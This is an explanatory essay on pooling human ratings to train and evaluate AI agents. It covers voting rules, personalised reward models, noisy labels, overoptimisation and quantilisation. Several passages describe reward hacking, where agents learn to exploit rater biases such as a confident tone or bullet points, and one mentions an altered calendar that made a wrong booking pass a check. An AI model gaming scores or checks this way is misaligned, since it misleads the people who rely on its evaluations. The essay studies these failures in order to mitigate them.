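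Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there was no other quantity that Harsanyi could have confused with these utilities. This reply concerns only the scale for one person, so we would still need a way to convert between different people's scales.

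One proposed common unit is the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. The idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparing utility between people. The Bradley–Terry model's unit looks similar, but it depends on how carefully a rater reads as well as on how much she cares. Money is another possible unit, though a dollar matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

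### The 60/40 case

Suppose we could compare utilities. Agent A never interrupts its user, and agent B asks before it spends money. 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B by 5 units. The average difference is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average. But if every rater always picks the agent she prefers, A wins 60% of the choices, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of ln(60/40) = 0.41.

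Real raters don't always choose the option they prefer, and this inconsistency can help identify the right winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If one unit here equals one unit in that model, A's supporters choose A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters choose B 99.3% of the time. A then wins 44% of all choices, and B leads by 0.24 units. B is the right winner, but this lead is only about a sixth of the true one.

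If A's supporters chose more consistently, picking A more than about 83% of the time, A would win again. Their inconsistency is the only sign in the data that their preference is weak, so more careful raters can lead to a worse result.

| Method | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Average utility | −1.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, raters never waver | +0.41 |
| Bradley–Terry, raters waver as above | −0.24 |
| Average after dividing by each rater's spread | +0.4 |

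The last row favours A because, with only two options, dividing by the spread makes the gap between them the same size for every rater, so the average amounts to a majority vote.

### What a single reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

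Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such pooled choices ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average rate at which people choose it over the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs compared equally often.

As a result, the winner can depend on which other options are included. Suppose each rater always answers consistently, and we add a third agent, C, to the 60/40 case. A's supporters rank the agents A, B, C, and B's supporters rank them B, C, A.

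| Agent | Chosen over the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody likes C best. This is the better result here, but it came about only because of where people ranked C. With a different third agent, A could have won.

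If everyone reports utilities in the same unit, squared-error regression on them finds the average instead, which is −1.4 in the 60/40 case. Choices give the same ranking as average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That may be roughly true when the deviations are careless mistakes, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from choices alone. They don't think the average is always the better goal, though, because a few people with extreme preferences could decide the result.

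### Learning a distribution instead of a number

Distributional preference learning has the reward model predict a range of utilities for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, while another divides the range into levels and predicts a probability for each. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about an answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the more harmless one in others. They trained reward models on the mixture without labeling which instruction applied to each pair. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions scored an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean.

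| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also used it cautiously. The test mixed two instructions rather than people with different values, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreement between raters.

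The method can't recover the strength of preferences in the 60/40 case either. If each rater always makes the same choice, the data show only that raters chose A 60% of the time. The version with a mean and variance uses symmetric bell curves, so it has to give A the higher mean. A developer would learn that raters disagree, but not that the minority cares five times as much.

### Other voting rules

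If the Borda count is a poor rule, a developer could use another, such as Nash learning from human feedback. This method treats training as a game in which two players each pick an answer, and each tries to pick the one the rater will prefer. The best strategy may be to choose at random among several answers. For example, a third of raters might rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each answer then loses to one of the others by two to one, and the best strategy is to pick each a third of the time.

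Gölz and colleagues compare such rules by their distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number β for how consistently people choose. With β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, the distortion of any rule is at least

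(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is 2.53, so no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. For large β, Nash learning comes close to this limit, while ordinary RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high. Training usually has to keep the language model close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this constraint, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

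These are worst cases from a mathematical model, and real users may be much easier to satisfy. The model also assumes that everyone has the same β, which amounts to assuming how one person's scores compare with another's. If each rater in the 60/40 case always makes the same choice, Nash learning picks A every time, because A wins the only comparison.

### A reward model for each person

Sometimes people don't have to share an agent. If everyone in the 60/40 case gets the agent they prefer, the average utility is 0.6 higher than if everyone gets B, and 2 higher than if everyone gets A. The developer doesn't need a common unit to see that this is better, because nobody is worse off than they would be with a shared agent.

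The difficulty is that a new user will answer only a few questions. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, therefore split the reward model into a shared part and a personal part:

reward for person h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The features φ describe an answer, and the model learns them from everyone's choices. Only the weights w differ between people, and a few dozen of a person's choices, or fewer, can be enough to estimate them. Nobody has to name the features or say which ones they care about.

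Barreto and colleagues tested this mainly with simulated raters. Personal weights made little difference for two of three new users when the raters mostly agreed. When the raters formed groups with opposite tastes, an ordinary reward model did no better than chance, but the personalised one still predicted new users' choices well. In another test, both models picked the best of 40 answers for a simulated user who liked long answers that reused words from the request. After 30 choices from that user, the personalised model's pick was better 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The simulated users had simple tastes and applied them consistently, so real users will probably need to answer more questions.

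Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer may need to limit the features or the weights to keep a model in line with ethical norms and scientific consensus. A user is entitled to have an agent book her window seats, but not to have it read her colleagues' private calendars to find cheaper dates. Decisions that affect other people still require some way to combine people's views.

### Weighting raters by expertise

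A developer could also give more weight to raters who are more often right. If raters make errors independently and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the expert outvotes two of the less accurate raters but not three.

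Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense for the chatbot's drug dose, where a pharmacist knows more than a crowdworker, but not for whether an agent should interrupt its user, where neither answer is wrong. The developer also needs an independent way to measure accuracy. If she measures it by agreement with the majority, she will give less weight to people with unusual values, as she might also do by filtering out inconsistent raters.

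### The incentive to exaggerate

Raters who care about the result may not answer honestly. Suppose five people would honestly score a run 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for an average of 6. The person who would give an 8 can give a 10 instead, which raises the average to 6.4, closer to her own opinion.

Dividing by the spread doesn't prevent this. Suppose a rater's honest scores for three agents are 10, 9 and 0. After rescaling, her favourite leads the second agent by only 0.22. If she reports 10, 0 and 0 instead, the lead is 2.1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, notes that every such rescaling is vulnerable to lying if it always picks an outcome that can't be improved for everyone and doesn't let one person decide everything.

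People can also manipulate choices by misstating their preferences. In the example with three agents, B won with an average of 70%. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates how much she cares about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the features that do matter. A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose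 between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result under extra assumptions about which behaviours the agent can learn. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature and uses cautious estimates where there is little data. A median is hard to manipulate. In the five-score example, it stays at 6 whether the last rater gives an 8 or a 10. But it also leaves out honest strong preferences. In the 60/40 case, for example, the median rater prefers A by 1 unit.

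Crowdworkers who never use the agent have little reason to lie about it. Lying is a greater risk when an agent learns from its own users, or when an organised group wants a chatbot to favour its politics.

### One standard or many

A developer could avoid pooling scores by writing its own standard and having raters apply it. It has to make value judgements anyway, since even the choice between a mean and a median affects whose preferences win. A written standard lets other people see and criticise these judgements. If the developer really decides alone, people can't sway the standard by exaggerating their preferences. The standard can also protect people who are missing from the data. For example, the admissions chatbot's developer could require the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant to anyone who might qualify.

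But this works only if the developer knows what those people need. A developer with no low-income students among its staff or raters might never think of the grant, though a few strong complaints in the data could have alerted it. A developer's staff may also share tastes that most users don't, and raters who follow its rules can't reveal this, even if they agree closely with each other.

A single standard is most convincing for facts and for harm to others. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on the user's taste, and customers whose records leak had no say in which agent the company used. For questions such as how often to interrupt, the developer has no better claim to be right than the user, so personal settings or personal reward models make more sense. Decisions that many people must share, such as the default for new users, are the hardest. The developer can at least try several rules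 for combining scores and look closely at the cases where the highest-scoring option changes. This requires storing each rater's answers under an anonymous ID, because the developer can't recover them from an average.

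## What errors in the scores do to training and evaluation

Some errors remain however a developer pools the raters' scores, and their effect depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a rater sometimes gives a Lisbon booking a point too many and sometimes a point too few, her average over last month's bookings will be about right. The errors do more damage when an agent proposes many plans and carries out the one with the highest score, because a plan can score highest by being overrated.

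### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose the agent writes 100 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rater's errors follow the same curve and are independent of the true values. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring plan has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

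Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With bell curves centred on 0, it is

expected true value = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

Both variances are 1 here, so the winning plan has an expected true value of about 1.8, half its score. The rater has no bias towards any kind of plan. The winner is overrated only because the agent picked it for its high score.

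A second rater can help show whether raters share this error. If it came only from the first rater's lapses of attention, the second rater's scores for the winning plans will average 1.8. If the winning plans have a confident tone that impresses everyone, the second rater will also give them about 3.5. Averaging five raters with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the winner's expected true value from 1.8 to 2.3, close to the 2.5 that perfect scores would achieve. If all five make the same errors, the expected true value stays at 1.8.

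Shared errors also do more harm in training than random lapses, because an agent can learn to trigger them. For example, if a confident tone earns an extra point every time, the agent can learn to use that tone.

### Rare, large errors

If rating errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are almost impossible, but real errors may not follow one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is average except for a flaw that the rater mistakes for a brilliant shortcut, so she scores it 10 points too high.

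| Plans to choose from | Expected score | True value | Score with rare large errors | True value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With ordinary errors, choosing from a longer list of plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value but still leads to a better choice. With the rare large errors, choosing from 1,000 plans is worse than choosing from 100, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 contains the flaw, and that plan will almost certainly have the highest score.

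*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If such errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of a plan approaches the average for all plans as its score rises. If the errors instead thin out as fast as a bell curve, and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the expected true value keeps rising with the score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

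A scale from 0 to 10 can't record the full severity of a disaster, but it limits any single error to 10 points. Stated payments have no such limit, so a labeller who adds three zeros by mistake can outweigh thousands of careful answers.

### Overoptimisation

In RLHF, the agent learns from a reward model trained on human ratings, and that model adds errors of its own. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer optimises against such a model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers without noise, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

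They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new model's probability π(x) for each answer x with the original model's probability π₀(x):

KL = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

It is 0 if the model hasn't changed. Picking the best of n answers has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for the best of 100. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

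best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the damage from further optimisation. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gold score of 1.25. By 60,000 answers the gold score has fallen to 1.16, although the small reward model's own score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on 60,000.

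This fall is called overoptimisation. Independent bell-curve errors can't cause it, because under the formula for the best of 100, true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

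Overoptimisation also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They compare the task to choosing among draws from a bell curve on the basis of noisy comparisons, and derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

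√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, doubling it would take the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a developer who started with 600 would need 130 billion. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

The curve fitted the experimental results well, although a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest reward model. In both studies, the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their setting leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people really want, so it can't show what happens when an agent learns to impress the raters themselves.

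### Noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's true preference. The gain still grew with the data in roughly the same way. But this was about the mildest kind of noise, because it was random and most likely to flip a label when the two answers were close in quality.

Even random noise doesn't average out completely. If a fraction e of labels flips at random, a true choice rate P turns into

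P′ = e + (1 − 2e)P

If 20% of labels are flipped, a preference rate of 75% becomes 65% and a rate of 99% becomes 79.4%. The order stays the same, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first utility gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.62 and the second from 4.6 to 1.35. The second gap was about four times the first and is now only about twice as large. Collecting more labels with the same noise gives a more precise estimate of these wrong gaps but doesn't correct them.

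A developer who knows e can solve the equation for P. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) develops corrections based on an explicit model of the noise. Correcting for noise is difficult because it varies from item to item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, and estimates that the share of noisy labels in public datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50%. Such estimates need a standard for the right answer, so they may count reasonable differences of taste as noise.

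RewardBench checks only how a reward model orders responses, so its results would miss the shrinking gaps between scores and make random noise look fairly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench when trained on clean labels and 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were corrupted at random. A systematic shift in the labels also made little difference, presumably because shifting all labels alike leaves most of the order intact.

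Errors that depend on the content of an answer are worse than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favoured shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped in favour of short answers, a method designed to withstand noise did worse than ordinary DPO, which does not correct for noise. Researchers often test only random flips, as in the noise experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). A method that passes such a test may still fail when raters share a preference for short or confident answers.

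Another approach is to give suspicious labels less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example in which the task was to answer with a single number from 1 to 14. The answer labelled as better began with the right number, 13, but continued with a series of extra problems, many of them solved wrongly. The algorithm estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was right. That seems sensible here, but as with removing extreme payments, the developer could discount the label from the one rater who noticed the wrong drug dose.

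### When a more accurate reward model is a worse teacher

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can reveal little about how training will turn out. The researchers used two AI judges with nearly equal accuracy to train copies of the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though the judge's rewards kept rising.

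Both judges explain their verdicts, so Lai and colleagues checked how often a correct verdict came with an unsound reason. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
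|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

If a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, a model trained on those scores will learn to write bullet points. This plausibly explains the collapse, but the two judges also differ in other ways. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the label "unsound" partly reflects disagreement with Gemini-3-Pro.

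Reinforcement learning makes progress by comparing scores, so it gets little guidance when they are nearly equal, even if they rank the answers correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave similar scores to the answers the language model was likely to write. It trained the language model more slowly than reward models that were right about only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. In the first rounds of training, some of these less accurate models even did better than the true reward.

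The Lisbon agent could run into the same problem as the car that never learned to drive because its crash penalty was so large. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a leak of customer records, 9.99 to booking the wrong hotel and 10 to a flawless booking. It ranks the three outcomes correctly, and perhaps gets the proportions right too. But if the agent never leaks anything in training, its scores will all be 9.99 or 10, which are too close together for it to learn quickly which hotel to book.

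Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, progress under an inaccurate reward model stops sooner and may reverse. They also show that perfect accuracy is always best for picking the best of n answers, because that method uses only the order of the scores.

How well a benchmark predicts results can therefore depend on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its scores correlate strongly with results from picking the best of n answers. For RLHF, it warns against simply taking the highest-scoring reward model, since results can get much worse if the reward model and the language model come from different model families. Benchmarks of personal preferences predict even less. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between scores on three benchmarks and the results of using the reward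 models ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

It is safer to evaluate the trained agent itself with fresh human ratings. To compare two agents on separate sets of runs, with one rating per run, a developer needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

ratings per agent. Here δ is the true difference between the agents' average scores and σ the standard deviation of the ratings. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the numbers are:

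| True difference | Ratings per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 |
| 0.5 points | 250 |
| 0.2 points | 1,570 |
| 0.1 points | 6,280 |

When two agents are close in quality, asking people to choose between them takes no fewer judgments than asking for scores. Showing that people prefer one agent takes about 190 comparisons if the true preference rate is 60%, 780 if it is 55% and 4,900 if it is 52%. Having both agents do the same tasks helps, because the variation due to task difficulty then cancels out.

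To compare agents, it is more efficient to rate many runs once each than to rate fewer runs several times. Suppose the variance between runs is 4 and the remaining variance is 6, as in the example of the intraclass correlation, and a developer can collect 500 ratings. If 500 runs are rated once each, the average score has a variance of 10/500 = 0.02. If 100 runs are rated five times each, the variance is 4/100 + 6/500 = 0.052, about the same as from rating 192 runs once each. Repeated ratings are still useful for judging a particular run.

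The number of raters matters as well. Suppose people's own preferences between the agents vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If only five people rate the runs, their average will typically differ from the wider public's average by about 1/√5 = 0.45 points, however many runs they rate.

None of these calculations covers a bias that all raters share, which can make a larger study more likely to rank agents wrongly. Suppose agent A deserves an average of 7.0 and agent B 6.8, but every rater gives B an extra half point because its reports sound more confident. B's expected score is then 7.3. With 10 ratings per agent, A still has a 37% chance of getting the higher average. That chance falls to 14% with 100 ratings per agent and to practically zero with 10,000.

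To find such a bias, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a small sample of runs that experts check against the airline's and hotel's records. If checking lowers B's scores by half a point more than A's, the developer can correct for that difference in the large study.

Choosing the highest-scoring option also inflates its score, as with the 100 plans. A developer who rates 20 versions of an agent and keeps the best should rate it again on new runs before announcing how good it is. The new ratings remove the inflation that comes from luck, but not any bias they share with the old ones.

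### Staying close to a reference

A common way to limit overoptimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before RLHF. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to the reference. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. People still have to supply the rewards, and the developer needs fresh human judgements to find out when further training starts to do harm.

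Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose that once in a million answers the original model writes something that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. If the new model writes it once in 100 answers and is otherwise unchanged, its average reward rises by 10 and the KL divergence is only 0.08. If the original also writes something overrated by a million points once in a trillion answers, the new model can instead gain the same 10 points by writing that once in 100,000 answers, with a divergence of just 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails the reward can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. The model is no more useful, because almost all its answers are the same as before.

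Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would wrongly score highly. The best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 for a gain of less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about those two models but don't cover later ones, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence that their more optimistic results require is probably absent in practice.

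### Allowing for uncertainty

Another response is to train several reward models and trust a score only where they agree. The developer can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores are far apart. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation, but one study's title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In the calculation for 100 plans, suppose half the error variance is shared by all the reward models and half is specific to each. Averaging five models reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and the best plan's expected true value rises from 1.8 to 2.0. Even averaging infinitely many models wouldn't raise it beyond 2.05, because the shared error would remain. Models trained on the same people's labels share those people's mistakes, so they can all agree on a wrong score.

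### Quantilisation

A quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of looking for the best one. The actions come from a base distribution, such as what people would do in the agent's place, and q is measured by probability under that distribution. With q = 0.1, the Lisbon agent could sample 1,000 plans like those a human assistant would write, score them and choose one of the best 100 at random. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

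This limits the damage from errors in the scores. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If human assistants' plans leak customer records once in 100,000 trips, the 0.1-quantiliser's plans leak them at most once in 10,000 trips. The bound holds even if the scores are completely wrong about leaks.

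A quantiliser chooses less ambitiously. With ordinary errors, a random plan from the top 10% has an expected true value of 1.24, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. With the rare large errors, the quantiliser picks a flawed plan at most 1% of the time, whereas the best of 1,000 is flawed 63% of the time. Like the quantiliser, picking the best of 10 makes no plan more than 10 times as likely to be chosen, but its expected true value with ordinary errors is only 1.09. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilisation is the best strategy under such a limit on harm.

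The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if people's ordinary plans are already dangerous, a quantiliser can be ten times as dangerous. The bound also weakens over many decisions. If the agent quantilises each of 20 steps separately, a particular combination of steps can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely, so the bound no longer protects against harm that arises only from the combination. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this. The method still relies on human judgements for the ranking and often for the base distribution, and someone has to choose q by deciding how much extra risk is acceptable.

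### Rubrics, automatic checks and AI judges

Developers can also replace the overall score with a rubric, which is a checklist of specific questions, but the weights on those questions are still human utility numbers. For example, a rubric might have ten items of equal weight, one of which is that no customer records left the company. A run that leaks records but does everything else right scores 9, while a harmless run with two formatting errors scores 8. The developer can either give the leak a larger weight, naturally based on answers to trade-off questions, or fail any run that leaks records. Failing the run is also a value judgement, because it implies that no booking is good enough to make up for a leak.

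Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect automatic checks, but a check covers only part of what people want. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used programs to test whether an answer obeyed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", then checked by hand that obeying hadn't made the answer worse in other ways. For mathematics, they took the majority answer among several attempts and again checked every item by hand. An agent trained on a check can exploit whatever the check leaves out, as with the altered calendar that made a wrong booking look right.

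AI judges can handle questions that no program can settle, and they cost much less than human raters. To label factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues required two language models to agree and spot-checked the results. But a judge trained on human preferences may have learned the raters' biases too, and developers usually measure its quality by its agreement with people.

Lai and colleagues tried to improve their judges by rewarding a correct verdict only if the reason for it was also sound. On HelpSteer3, the share of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts that had unsound reasons fell from 46.9% with training on verdicts alone to 29.2% with the new method. Accuracy hardly changed (76.3% against 75.5%), but the language models trained with such judges improved. Gemini-3-Pro supplied the reference reasons, which for HelpSteer3 it based on the comments of several human reviewers, so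 people's judgements still influenced the trained language models through Gemini-3-Pro and the judge.

### Which uses tolerate today's errors

Today's scores can show when one agent is clearly better than another, provided that raters see both agents' runs under the same conditions and neither agent has learned to please them. A few hundred ratings can reveal a half-point difference even if single ratings are unreliable. Scores are also good enough for rejecting bad plans or choosing among a handful. If scoring errors are as large as the real differences between plans, the highest-scored of ten plans is still, on average, 1.1 standard deviations better than the mean plan, compared with 1.5 if the scores had no errors.

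Long training against a fixed reward model is much riskier, but it is reasonable if the developer stops early, collects new ratings as the agent changes, and tests the result with evidence not used in training. Ranking nearly equal agents requires thousands of ratings and a bias smaller than the difference between the agents, and few studies can show that their bias is that small. Using the scores to weigh a small benefit against a large harm is even riskier, because it depends on how far apart the utilities are, which is less reliable than their order.

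Rare, severe harms involve all these problems at once. If raters see no leak in n runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent leaks less than once in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a leak. If raters need ten minutes to read each run, they will spend 50,000 hours reading.

Raters' mistakes can also hide real differences between agents. Suppose an agent leaks records once in 10,000 runs, and raters catch 90% of leaks but wrongly report one in 0.1% of clean runs. In 100,000 runs they will report about 109 leaks, of which only 9 are real. An agent that leaks twice as often will produce about 118 reports, but chance alone typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 15, so raters could read 100,000 runs from each agent and still not know which is safer.

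For such harms, a developer shouldn't rely on the score to keep the agent safe. Requiring approval before each risky step helps if the overseer can recognise the danger. An agent without access to the customer database can't leak it, whatever score its plan receives.
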